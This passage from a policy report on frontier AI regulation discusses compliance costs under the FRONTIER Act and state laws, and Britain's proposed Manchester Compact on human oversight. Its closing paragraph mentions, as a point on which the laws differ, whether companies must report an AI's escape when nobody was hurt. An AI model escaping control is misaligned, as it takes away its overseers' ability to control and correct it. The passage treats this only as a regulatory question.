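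Cost is a weaker objection to these texts than to most AI laws. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that the bill concerns only a handful of companies and spares start-ups. An audit is a minor expense for a company that has spent $1 billion on AI. Delay could cost much more, since an emergency order might keep a finished model off the market for months. Complying with three slightly different state laws also involves some duplicated work, although their shared definitions limit it.

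### The Manchester Compact

Britain has no law on frontier models. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office. Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027 and plans to use it to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. A parliamentary committee had asked for a British AI bill in September, but Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham wants international principles to come first.

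Countries should find it easier to agree on principles than on a treaty, especially as the American and Chinese governments have both said that humans should control AI. But principles would not bind developers until countries wrote them into their own laws. Those countries would then have to settle the points on which the existing texts differ, such as whether a company must report an AI's escape if nobody was hurt.
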